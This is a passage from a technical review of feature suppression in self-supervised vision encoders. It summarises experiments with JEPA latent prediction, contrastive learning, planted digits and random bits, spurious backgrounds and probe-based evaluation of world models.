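Fresh sensor noise also limits how faint a harmful pattern can be, because it weakens a faint nuisance just as it weakened the faint signal in the linear example. If one pixel of a fixed pattern has variance 0.01, fresh noise with variance 0.0001 leaves the pixel's correlation between frames at 0.99, but noise with variance 0.01 cuts it to 0.5. A clean camera may therefore be more vulnerable to faint fixed patterns than a noisy one, if the signal remains visible through the noise.

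## Synthetic experiments with unpredictable but relevant signals

Fixed noise displaces a signal because the noise is easier to predict. A signal can also disappear when nothing in the past predicts its next value, even if it is visible in every frame. A card player, for example, has to react to each new card even though the previous one didn't help predict it. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built such a signal into small images and tested whether encoders kept it.

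### A visible cue with a random future

Each image in the main environment is 12 by 12 greyscale pixels. A 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows a single bit, and four overlaid gratings fill the background. The gratings move by a fixed rule, so the current background exactly determines the next one. An agent earns a reward whenever its action matches the current bit. The patch covers about 6% of the image and is easy to see, so the signal is not a small modulation.

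Pendharkar varied two properties of the bit independently. The bit is controllable if the agent's action determines its next value, and relevant if it determines the reward. The critical case is a bit that is relevant but not controllable. It keeps its value from one step to the next with probability $p$:

$$P(c_{t+1} = c_t) = p$$

If we write the bit as −1 or 1, the correlation between successive values is $2p - 1$. At $p = 0.5$, each value is an independent coin toss and the correlation is zero. At $p = 1$, the bit never changes within a sequence. The reward depends on the bit in the same way for every $p$, so changing $p$ changes how predictable the signal is without changing how useful it is.

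All the objectives trained the same encoder architecture, with a 128-dimensional code, on 20,000 transitions. The latent-prediction models used variance and covariance terms like VICReg's and took their targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the bit, averaged over three random seeds. The uncontrollable versions used $p = 0.5$. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

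| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, predictor also receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, extra loss for inferring the action | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

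In the critical case, the probe performed at chance on representations from latent prediction (0.51 accuracy in Pendharkar's main comparison) but recovered the bit every time from those learned by reconstruction. Pendharkar also trained a small nonlinear network to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the bit, in case the bit was stored nonlinearly. The estimate was 0.00 nats for latent prediction and 0.69 for reconstruction, the maximum for one bit. The representations that lacked the bit had an effective rank of 38 to 42, so the failure was feature suppression rather than collapse.

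Pendharkar contrasts this outcome with bisimulation, a theory that treats two states as equivalent only if they lead to the same rewards. By that standard, an encoder must represent the two values of the bit differently. In one of Pendharkar's training runs, the distance between the average whitened representations for the two values was 1.998 for reconstruction and 0.105 for latent prediction. If the whitening used the covariance of all the representations, the largest possible distance for a balanced bit is 2, and at a distance of 0.105 a linear readout explains about 0.3% of the bit's variance.

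The two-by-two design provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Making the bit relevant changes only the reward, which none of the objectives in the table uses. With random actions, the models therefore train on the same kind of data whether or not the bit is relevant, and their scores match across each pair of columns. Relevance matters only when the loss includes the reward, and Pendharkar found that adding a small amount of reward information recovered the relevant bits.

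The results in the controllable columns are harder to explain. Pendharkar's introduction describes a controllable, relevant feature as one that every objective keeps, but latent prediction lost it. The plain version's failure makes sense because random actions make the bit's next value random too. But the second version's encoder also dropped the bit, even though its predictor receives the action, which removes that uncertainty. The same thing happened to the agent's dot in the 2022 moving-dot study. This is possibly because the background is perfectly predictable as well, so encoding the bit gives no advantage over encoding more of the background. The 0.67 in the last row comes from a single seed that reached 1.00 while the other two stayed near chance.

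Pendharkar repeated the critical test in two other environments. In a grid world, latent prediction again scored 0.51 and reconstruction 1.00. Effective rank was only about 3, but it was equally low for the reconstruction model, which kept the bit, so the low rank reflects the simplicity of the images. In the other environment, with 32-by-32 images, latent prediction recovered the bit perfectly at $p = 1$ and scored 0.61 at $p = 0.5$, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across seeds. This is the most direct evidence that predictability affects whether latent prediction keeps the bit. However, a separate test of code size gave 0.52 for the same environment and code size at $p = 0.5$. With only three seeds, one run that partly kept the bit could account for much of the gap between 0.61 and 0.52.

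The study has a single author, uses only small artificial images and tests no pretrained model. Pendharkar presents it as evidence that the failure exists, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in natural data. The study also has no untrained encoder for comparison. Random weights often preserve a visible patch, as they preserved the ball in Karmann and colleagues' Pong experiment, so we can't tell whether training removed the bit or never made it easy to read.

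### A random signal that predicts something else

An encoder can keep a signal that is partly random. Mikulasch and Zenke simulated signals with a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, mixed with a 15-dimensional nuisance that was new at every step. With the better two of four methods for estimating entropy, linear readouts of the learned representation explained at least 98% of the signal's variance. When they relaxed the assumptions of their theorem one at a time, recovery depended most on whether the context helped to predict the signal. The context doesn't help to predict Pendharkar's coin toss, which counts as nuisance under Mikulasch and Zenke's definition.

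A completely random signal can still be worth encoding if it helps predict other features. In Pendharkar's images, the bit has no effect on the background, so it predicts nothing. Ranking features by their own predictability puts the bit last. Predictive closure, which compares whole sets of features, also excludes it, because encoding it adds an unpredictable value to the next representation without improving any other prediction. Pendharkar's result therefore doesn't favor either account.

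Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs on sequences of collages made from small CIFAR-10 photographs, with a code of only three numbers so that features had to compete for space. The loss weighted prediction at 0.9 and SIGReg at 0.1. Unless noted otherwise, they trained each model with three seeds and tested the frozen encoders on photographs not used in training.

The first experiment uses two photographs and a tiny traffic light, a 4-by-4 patch on a 64-by-64 canvas. At every step, one photograph stays and a new one replaces the other. With probability $q$, the light's colour determines which photograph changes, and otherwise the choice is random. For every value of $q$, the light takes a random colour at each step and each photograph has a 50% chance of staying, so $q$ changes only how useful the light is for predicting which photograph changes.

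The light identifies the photograph that will change with probability $(1+q)/2$. The most information it can add about the next pair of photographs, in bits, is

$$1 - h\!\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right), \qquad h(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

This is 0 at $q = 0$, 0.19 at $q = 0.5$, 0.46 at $q = 0.75$ and 1 at $q = 1$. As $q$ rose, probes recovered the light's colour more accurately, even though its future colour was still a 50/50 chance. A ranking based on each feature's own predictability does not explain this increase. The patch's small size did not keep it out of the code, although it covered only 0.4% of the canvas, a much smaller share than Pendharkar's.

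### Competition between groups of images

In a second experiment, Levy and colleagues kept one group of features unchanged and made its rival more predictable. Four photographs, A, B, C and D, fill a two-by-two collage. A photograph can move to its partner's position in the next frame, and if it doesn't, a new photograph appears there. The copying probabilities are:

| Photograph now | Position in the next frame | Probability |
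|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1.00 |
| A | B | 0.60 |
| D | C | 0.90 |
| C | D | $p_D$, from 0.60 to 1.00 |

Neither pair provides information about the other. When $p_D$ was 0.60, probes detected the photographs in A and B better than those in C and D. When it was 1.00, they detected those in C and D better in all three training runs. Nothing about A and B had changed, so their predictability cannot explain why the encoder represented them less well. However, the probes only test whether a particular photograph is present, so they would also succeed with a code that recorded both photographs in a pair but not their positions.

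A third experiment tested whether a predictable group can become too large for the encoder to keep. The A/B pair stayed fixed, with an average copying probability of 0.85. The other group was a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs, with a higher average of 0.93. In all three runs, each increase in the cycle's size made its photographs harder to detect. The encoder represented the cycle better than the A/B pair when the cycle had 2 photographs, but worse when it had 16.

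The reversal is consistent with predictive closure, because a code that can hold only part of a long cycle leaves out photographs needed to predict the ones it keeps. Levy and colleagues held the cycle's total area nearly constant so that larger cycles would not take up more of the canvas, which made the individual photographs smaller as their number grew. Smaller photographs may be harder for the encoder to read, so part of the decline could come from image size. The reversal was also less reliable with half the SIGReg weight, occurring in only one of three runs.

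Low probe scores would mean little if the models had failed to learn the sequences, so Levy and colleagues tested whether each prediction was closer to the real next frame than to a frame that could not have followed, with chance at 50%. The predictions were closer to the real frame 77% of the time for the models with the traffic light at $q = 1$, and 89–97% of the time for the models trained on two pairs.

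### Steering one image through another

If features enter a code together, an intervention that targets one should also affect the features paired with it and those competing with it. Levy and colleagues tested this on the two pairs by adding a decoder that reconstructed a coarse, 4-by-4 version of photograph C from the code. At the largest weight on the reconstruction loss, probes detected D almost as accurately as C for every value of $p_D$, although the decoder was never trained to reconstruct D. A and B became harder to detect. The main result comes from one training run per setting, but the overall pattern was the same when they repeated the test with half and double the SIGReg weight.

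In the other intervention, a second encoder compressed C into three numbers, which the predictor received alongside the main code. This should favour D, because C helps to predict what will appear in D's position. Probes on the main code detected D better when $p_D$ was 0.75 or higher, but worse at 0.60, where C determines D least often.

The effects on the other photographs only partly fit the theory. A became easier to detect at every setting, and B became harder at most. Predictive closure does not explain why A and B would differ, because in this experiment they are useful only as a pair. The second encoder also gave the system extra capacity, so a photograph missing from the main code could still be available to the predictor through the second encoder, or through both codes together.

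Levy and colleagues suggest that actions work like this extra input, which would lead an action-conditioned JEPA to favour whatever the agent can affect. They had not tested this with real actions, and two other experiments show no such benefit. Pendharkar's encoder lost the controllable bit even when the predictor received the action. In the bouncing-ball world of Zhu and colleagues, the predictor also received the actions that moved the red ball, but distances between the 128-number representations did not reflect the ball's position. A planner using these representations brought the ball to a target four steps away in only 1.1% of trials.

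These failures don't contradict predictive closure, which doesn't determine whether an encoder keeps a controlled feature or other content that is just as predictable.

### Why a larger code did not rescue the cue

Predictive closure assumes that the code is too small to hold everything in the observation, and Levy and colleagues ensured this by using a code of three numbers. Pendharkar's cue carries one bit, which should fit easily into a larger code. Yet as the code grew from 16 to 1,024 numbers, probe accuracy for latent prediction rose only from 0.510 to 0.558.

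One explanation is that the regulariser requires more entropy as the number of dimensions grows, so a wider code also has more to fill. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) also warns that widening a representation does not by itself add information. Pendharkar's background can supply a lot of predictable variation. Each moving grating is a mixture of two fixed patterns, so four gratings span at most eight linear directions. An effective rank of about 40 therefore suggests that the encoder added many nonlinear functions of the background, all as predictable as the background itself.

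*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports the same kind of filling in a simpler setting. Its encoder had 16 outputs for a world with only two hidden variables. The outputs occupied about four directions, measured by the participation ratio, and linear functions of the hidden variables explained only 65% of their variance. Nonlinear functions of the same two variables accounted for the rest. In a world with eight hidden variables and a different process for generating observations, however, 16 outputs occupied only eight directions.

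However, a lack of space in the code cannot fully explain why the bit is left out, because an effective rank of about 40 leaves much of a 128-number code unused. Encoding the bit would have used one more direction without improving any prediction. By the linear rule $1 - \rho^2$, a unit-variance coordinate that carries the unpredictable bit has a loss of 1, while one that carries a predictable function of the background can have a loss near 0. Widening the code doesn't change these losses. Only the regulariser could encourage encoding the bit, because it penalises redundant coordinates. Pendharkar suggests that strain on the covariance term may explain the slight rise in accuracy at the largest sizes.

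The two studies also differ in how predictable the details competing with the random signal are. Recording the traffic light adds one bit of uncertainty about its own next colour and can remove at most one bit about the photographs, so at best it adds no net uncertainty. That is enough for it to be preferred in the collages, where recording one more balanced yes-or-no detail of a photograph adds at least half a bit of uncertainty because each photograph has a 50% chance of disappearing. In Pendharkar's images, recording further detail about the background adds none. According to the theory, even a patch that controlled the background's next movement would therefore be only as good to record as that detail, and the outcome would depend on training.

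The training methods also differ. Levy and colleagues trained without stop-gradient, so the encoder could lower the loss by removing unpredictable features from the target. With Pendharkar's slowly updated targets, training pushed the encoder neither to remove the bit nor to keep it. Predictive closure describes encoders that minimise the full loss, so it explains Pendharkar's result only indirectly.

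## Planted image features and the link to shortcut learning

Features can displace one another in still images too. When contrastive learning uses altered copies of photographs, the encoder learns to match copies of the same photograph. Any feature that survives the alterations and differs between photographs helps it find the match. If one easy feature is enough, the loss can fall close to its minimum without the encoder learning the harder ones. Several groups demonstrated this between 2020 and 2023, mostly by planting features in images so that they could control how much each one helped.

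### Competing digits and random bits

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) mainly uses SimCLR, which makes two views of an image by randomly cropping and recolouring it, and uses the other images in the batch as negatives. The recolouring already helps prevent the model from matching views by colour, which would be easy because two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours. Without recolouring, SimCLR learns much worse representations of objects.

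To plant a feature that these alterations would not remove, the researchers added a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to each ImageNet photograph, copying it to nine fixed places. Using more distinct digit images made the photographs easier to tell apart by their digits. As the number of distinct digit images grew, linear probes on SimCLR's representations identified the digits more accurately and the photographed objects much less accurately. The digits had little effect on networks trained on the object labels.

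A second dataset showed two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for the small digit, in percent. The temperature divides the similarity scores in the loss, and a lower temperature gives more weight to negatives that resemble the positive.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
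|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, accuracy fell almost to the level of an untrained encoder. Each digit appeared alone on the canvas in the probe's images, so the large digit was not hiding the small one during the test. SimCLR also kept an accuracy of about 99% when it trained on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects did not cause the drop.

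Cropping is a likely explanation. The small digit covers 3% of the canvas and the largest covers half, so two random crops are much more likely to share part of the large digit. When only one crop contains the small digit, encoding it makes the two views harder to match. The large digit's size therefore gives it much the same advantage that a fixed background in video gets from persisting across frames.

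Chen and colleagues also planted a feature unrelated to the picture. They drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary and added one constant channel to the image for each bit. The alterations did not touch these extra channels, so both views had the same bits. A few bits sharply reduced accuracy on MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size, or adding a memory of earlier negatives, did not prevent this. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also failed in a preliminary test. The bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder of the same size, which has to reconstruct the picture as well as the bits.

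So few bits are enough because even fifteen allow 32,768 patterns. If every pattern is equally likely, an image in a batch of 1,024 has a pattern that no other image shares about 97% of the time, so the bits alone nearly always identify the match. Larger batches help only a little, because each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to make shared patterns as common. Chen and colleagues point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

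### Colour, texture and shape

More thorough training would not necessarily solve the problem. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that, for any given feature, some encoders that minimise InfoNCE suppress it and others keep it. They define a feature as suppressed if the encoder's representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value.

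Their proof assumes that an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and that alterations never make two different images identical. With infinitely many negatives, an encoder that outputs only the first feature minimises the loss in the same way as the background-copying encoder does for video. An encoder that outputs only the second feature does equally well, and neither feature is more persistent than the other.

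The researchers then trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, texture and shape, with ten possible values for each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but texture and shape worse. Similarly, on photographs with digits pasted over them, a lower loss went with better digit recognition and worse object recognition. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss could therefore produce a worse encoder for a task that depends on shape. These correlations are across separate runs, so they do not show that shape recognition gets worse as the loss falls within a single run.

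The difficulty of telling images apart determined which features the encoder learned. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by lowering the temperature or by picking negatives that resembled the positive. When the task was easy, the encoder represented colour well but texture and shape poorly. Making it harder improved texture and shape but worsened colour. Texture was easier to read from the representation than shape in every case.

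A second theorem explains the trade-off. Suppose that each image has the same colour as all its negatives. Colour then can't help to find the match, and the images of each colour have to spread evenly over the whole sphere to be distinguishable. The representations therefore have the same distribution for every colour, so every optimal encoder suppresses colour. Gulati and Nemenman's remedy for fixed noise, drawing negatives from the same recording, works the same way, because all the candidates then share the noise. This remedy would harm a later task that needed something constant within each recording.

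### Variance and the size of the code

If the loss has many equally good solutions, something else must determine which one training finds. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this question with a linear encoder. Each input is a vector that combines a class feature (say, dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one of several irrelevant features (such as a background of grass or forest) and noise. The alterations redraw the noise and leave the features alone. The loss is

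$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where $x^+$ is another view of the same input and $x^-$ is a view of a random one. A short calculation shows what this loss leaves open. Let the encoder have $p$ outputs and let $M = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x)^\top]$. Without noise, the loss is

$$L = \lVert M - I \rVert^2 - p$$

and it reaches its minimum when $M$ is the identity matrix. Any $p$ uncorrelated features achieve this once the encoder has rescaled them, whatever their original variance. All the features survive the alterations perfectly, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one to another.

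However, the weights differ. The encoder must multiply a feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ by $1/\sigma$ to give it unit variance, so a feature with larger variance needs a smaller weight. Xue and colleagues proved that, when the code is too small for all the features, the minimiser with the smallest weights keeps the features with the largest variance. The calculation treats the constant term as one more feature, with variance 1. If the class feature is not among those kept, its weight is exactly zero. They also proved that other minimisers of the same training loss keep the class feature.

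Gradient descent behaved as if it were biased toward small weights. In simulations with a class feature of variance 0.64, the encoder stopped using that feature once an irrelevant feature had a larger variance. When the two variances were equal, a run could keep either feature. Xue and colleagues call this tendency toward small weights simplicity bias. They note that researchers still disagree about which kind of simple solution gradient descent tends to find in such problems, so the theorem on the smallest weights does not fully explain training.

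The theorem suggests using a larger code, and this helped on photographs with random bits added. With two random bits added to CIFAR-10, accuracy on the finer categories rose from 34% to 77% as the network's width setting increased from 4 to 128. Some of that gain may have come from the wider network's extra capacity, regardless of any effect on suppression.

A larger code does not always help. Xue and colleagues proved that the smallest-weight solution drops the class feature at any code size when there are enough irrelevant features for each image to have its own, and the alterations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact. They also found that enlarging the code did not solve the problem on MNIST with 15 random bits. A larger code also helped little with Pendharkar's random cue.

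A more recent simulation shows that many small features can also displace a few large ones. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used generated points with 18 coordinates. Only the first two distinguished the two classes, and the other 16 contained independent noise with variance 5. The paper's formulas imply variances of about 137 and 61 for the two informative coordinates. The alterations added fresh noise of variance 1 to every coordinate. In the one run reported, a classifier that used SimCLR's ten-number representations reached 58% accuracy, little better than guessing. Training the same encoder with a different loss raised accuracy to 85%, so the encoder was able to represent the classes.

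Individually, the informative coordinates were larger than the noise coordinates and survived the alterations better, but the 16 noise coordinates together were more useful for matching. The two views share about 14 bits of information through the noise coordinates and at most 7 through the two informative ones. The total shared information may therefore matter more than the size of any one feature when the task is to identify individual points.

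### Supervised shortcuts and simplicity bias

Networks trained on labels also rely on easy features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as decision rules that work on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In their demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned location instead of shape, so it classified new images of this kind well, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when location no longer indicated the shape.

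They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

Both shortcuts worked because the easy feature predicted the label. If pneumonia had been equally common at every hospital, recognising the hospital would not have helped. In self-supervised learning, the easy feature does not need to predict the label. The random bits are independent of the digits, and dust on a lens is independent of the pendulum's angle, but both help to match views or frames. The failure can therefore occur without any change in the data. A supervised shortcut fails only when the test data differ from the training data, but an encoder that omits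 the angle is useless to the physicist even on new films made in the same way.

Supervised and contrastive training both seem to favour simple features. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Robinson and colleagues likewise found texture easier to decode than shape from their contrastive encoders, and they suggest that the preference for colour in easy tasks is analogous to simplicity bias in supervised networks.

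Labels can also lead a network to discard features. Xue and colleagues trained a contrastive network on photographs from 100 categories, but labeled each photograph only with one of 20 broader classes. Accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 classes kept rising. The network learned the finer distinctions and then lost them, because lowering the loss did not require them.

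### Spurious features without labels

In natural photographs, a nuisance variable can help match views and also correlate with the signal a later task needs. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases in self-supervised encoders. It defines a feature as spurious if it correlates strongly with the task-relevant signal in most of the training data but is not useful for the later task. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds, mostly against land backgrounds, and water birds, mostly against water backgrounds.

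They tested how well the birds and the backgrounds could still be told apart after the usual alterations by training classifiers to distinguish groups of altered images. A high error rate means that the alterations have made the groups hard to distinguish. The average error was 25.3% for groups with the same background and different types of bird, but only 11.2% for groups with the same type of bird and different backgrounds. The alterations had therefore obscured the birds more than the backgrounds, which makes the background the better feature for matching views. The order was the same in the other three datasets they measured, although in one of them the error rates were closer, at 16.3% and 13.6%.

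They then trained encoders with SimSiam, a method that uses no negative pairs, and fitted linear probes on balanced data in which the background no longer predicted the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was still only 48.3%. On MetaShift, another set of photographs, accuracy on the worst group was 42.3%.

This differs from earlier findings in supervised networks, where retraining only the last layer on balanced data often corrected the errors. Those networks had encoded the signal, and only their final decision rule relied on the background. In Hamidieh and colleagues' encoders, the bird itself was hard to read with a linear probe, which is closer to feature suppression. Hamidieh and colleagues trained these encoders from random weights on fairly small datasets, and they expected encoders pretrained on ImageNet to do better.

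Balancing the data during self-supervised training did not reliably help either. Three resampling methods changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by −0.3 to +3.0 points. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a planted spurious feature, the same methods lowered it by 8 to 19 points. Some of the loss may come from discarding or repeating images during resampling. The result also makes sense if the encoder learns the background more readily because the alterations leave it intact, since balancing the groups does not change that.

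In *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat one view in each pair as an implicit label for the other, which makes self-supervised learning resemble supervised classification. A batch of 256 images becomes a classification task with 256 classes. The random bits then do correlate with a label, because they identify the image. Qiang and colleagues prove, within their causal model of how views arise, that a trained encoder uses nuisance variables such as background to judge whether two views match.

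They also choose batches so that the nuisance should be independent of the implicit label. This raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 70.5% to 73.7%. The improvement is only weak evidence for their explanation, because the test and training photographs come from the same source. Grouping images with similar nuisances also makes matching harder, and Robinson and colleagues had already shown that harder matching changes which features an encoder learns.

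### A nuisance that reverses at test time

A spurious feature can mislead a predictive model even if the signal is among its inputs. Resani and Shi (2026) tested this in *Do-JEPA* with Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. Their models directly received the positions of the agent and block, with added sensor noise, along with nuisance variables that did not affect the movement. In training, the nuisance correlated at 0.95 with the contact geometry, the relative placement of the agent and block. The researchers reversed the correlation at test time.

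Prediction error rose by a factor of 2.9 in an ordinary model and 3.1 in a model with gates that restrict which variables can affect one another. Training on pairs of inputs that differed only in the nuisance closed 72% of the gap in one run and 85% in the other, which is evidence that the models had relied on the nuisance.

A nuisance of this kind is useful because the sensors are noisy. Suppose a model must estimate a quantity with variance 1 from a sensor with noise of variance 0.01 and a nuisance that has a correlation of 0.95 with the quantity. Under Gaussian assumptions, the best estimate from the sensor alone has a mean squared error of 0.0099. Using the nuisance as well reduces the error to 0.0091. If the correlation then reverses, the error of the combined estimate rises to about 0.040, more than four times its earlier value. Training therefore favours using the nuisance because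 it reduces the error by 8%, although relying on it exposes the model to a much larger increase. With a perfect sensor, the nuisance would add nothing and the model could ignore it.

The models received the relevant variables directly, so the experiment tests how a predictor uses its inputs rather than what an encoder keeps. Resani and Shi also built an image version, with a border pattern as the nuisance and representations from a pretrained encoder. Changing the pattern moved these representations about three times as far as one step of physical movement did. Linear probes still recovered the block's position with an error of about 5 pixels, compared with 113 for a trivial guess, so the encoder had kept the signal despite the large nuisance. A predictor trained on its output could still have learned to depend on the pattern.

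### Whether "shortcut" is the right word

Some researchers treat feature suppression as a form of shortcut learning. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio representations, does so on the grounds that a model uses whichever feature lowers the loss most easily and need not represent the others. Robinson and colleagues also call the easy features shortcuts.

An encoder can satisfy its objective by matching views and still have learned a shortcut. The network that classified stars and moons by location also satisfied its objective, since its loss measured only whether it labelled the training images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by comparison with an intended solution, which they say is "in the eye of the beholder" and which a network can't infer from the training data. The designers of contrastive methods do have intended solutions, since they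 recolour images to stop encoders from relying on colour.

A better objection is that a supervised shortcut eventually fails at the task the network was trained for, as when the pneumonia classifier failed to detect pneumonia in new hospitals. An encoder that relies on random bits can keep matching views perfectly and fail only at a task that nobody specified during training. Whether it has failed depends on which task is chosen. The encoder that ignores the objects in ImageNet photographs would still be useful to someone who wants to read the digits pasted on them.

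Chen and colleagues accordingly use the term "competing features", which does not imply that any of the features is wrong. Wu and colleagues define suppression relative to a chosen set of targets, and they count any error in recovering a target with a linear readout as suppression. Robinson and colleagues count a feature as suppressed only if it has no influence at all on the distribution of representations. The encoders that classified small digits with 88% accuracy would therefore show suppression under Wu and colleagues' definition but not under Robinson and colleagues'.

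Calling the random bits a "shortcut" is fair if the word means an easy feature that satisfies the training objective without producing the ability the designer wanted, but it can wrongly suggest that breaking a correlation in the data would fix the problem. Photographs of cows on beaches can teach a classifier not to rely on grass to recognize cows. The random bits, however, are already uncorrelated with the digits, so collecting more digits with more random bits would leave the encoder with the same easy way to match them.

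## How a missing signal shows in the learned representation

Karmann and colleagues wanted to see everything an encoder keeps or loses, rather than look only for a feature planted in the data, so they built three simple video games in which they could set and measure every variable. In Pong, the agent moves both bats, a ball flies between them and a scoreboard changes whenever someone scores. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over cacti while clouds drift past and a row of hearts counts its lives. In Golf, a player steers a ball around sliding bars and a rotating cross, against a background of wood grain.

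All the models used LeWorldModel's encoder, which outputs 192 numbers, and trained on 10 million four-frame episodes. Excluding velocities, the game state has only 6 variables in Pong and Golf and 8 in Dino, so 192 numbers were more than enough to represent it. The researchers then fitted their six-layer probe to a million samples and counted a feature as kept if the probe's normalised error was at most 0.1, where 1 means the probe recovered nothing.

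The table gives errors averaged over three training runs. The inverse-dynamics model predicts which action was taken, given the representations of two successive frames.

| Game | Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel, default | LeWorldModel, tuned | Inverse dynamics, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 1.001 |
| | Bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
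| | Score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 1.002 |
| Dino | Dinosaur | 0.116 | 0.983 | 0.751 | 0.028 |
| | Cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.434 |
| | Clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 0.059 | 1.075 |
| | Hearts | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.787 |
| | Sky colour | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| Golf | Ball | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.002 |
| | Cross | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.986 |
| | Bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
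| | Wood background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 1.003 |

In Pong, LeWorldModel kept the slowly changing score and lost the ball and bats. The inverse-dynamics model kept only the bats, which the actions control directly. MotionJEPA, the method proposed in the same study, kept all twelve features with the same encoder and code size, so a weak encoder did not cause either result.

The tuned column comes from a search over ten SIGReg weights for each game. In Pong, the search cut LeWorldModel's average error from 0.658 to 0.061 with a weight of 100, the largest value tried and about 1,100 times the default. Dino improved less, from 0.394 to 0.282, and the representation still failed to capture the dinosaur and the cactus. Golf hardly changed, from 0.763 to 0.760. Maes and colleagues present the SIGReg weight as the only setting of LeWorldModel that needs tuning, and suggest finding it by repeatedly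 halving the search range. But any such search needs a score to compare runs, and Karmann and colleagues used the probe's error, which requires the true state of the game.

### Comparing with an untrained encoder

LeWorldModel's failures on the Pong and Golf balls look alike unless we compare the trained encoder with an untrained one. In Pong, the probe could read the ball before training but not after. In Golf, it could barely read the ball at either point, so LeWorldModel never learned to represent it, although the inverse-dynamics results show that the encoder could have.

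Random weights preserve so much because they mix the variables of an image without selectively discarding any. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classical result to show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth variable from enough random features. In the paper's simulation with two hidden variables, about 100 random features were enough for a nearly perfect score. A good probe score is therefore evidence of learning only if it beats the score of an untrained encoder.

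They propose also running the probe backwards. If $v$ is the vector of true variables, the reverse score is the share of the representation's variance that a linear function of $v$ explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{W,\,b}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wv - b \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x) \rVert^2}$$

With 1,024 features, this score was about 0.2 for a network with random weights, 0.78 for one trained to output the variables, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. An ordinary linear probe scored close to 1 in all three cases. The reverse score can be low even when the variables are present, because they may account for only a small part of the variance or lie along curves that a linear function can't follow.

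### Training loss and effective rank

To see when features disappear, Karmann and colleagues also trained a probe alongside the encoder, without letting the probe's errors affect the encoder. In Dino, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 by step 5,000, rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000 and did not recover in the remaining 58,000 steps. The training loss did not reflect this change. The objective does not include the dinosaur's position, so the encoder can discard that information and still reduce the loss by predicting the clouds, hearts and sky better.

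The encoder clearly lost information about the dinosaur during training, because a new probe fitted to the finished encoder also failed to read it. Whether the encoder had first learned the dinosaur is uncertain. A fully trained probe could already read it from random weights with an error of 0.116, so the early improvement may come from the probe learning to read what was there from the start.

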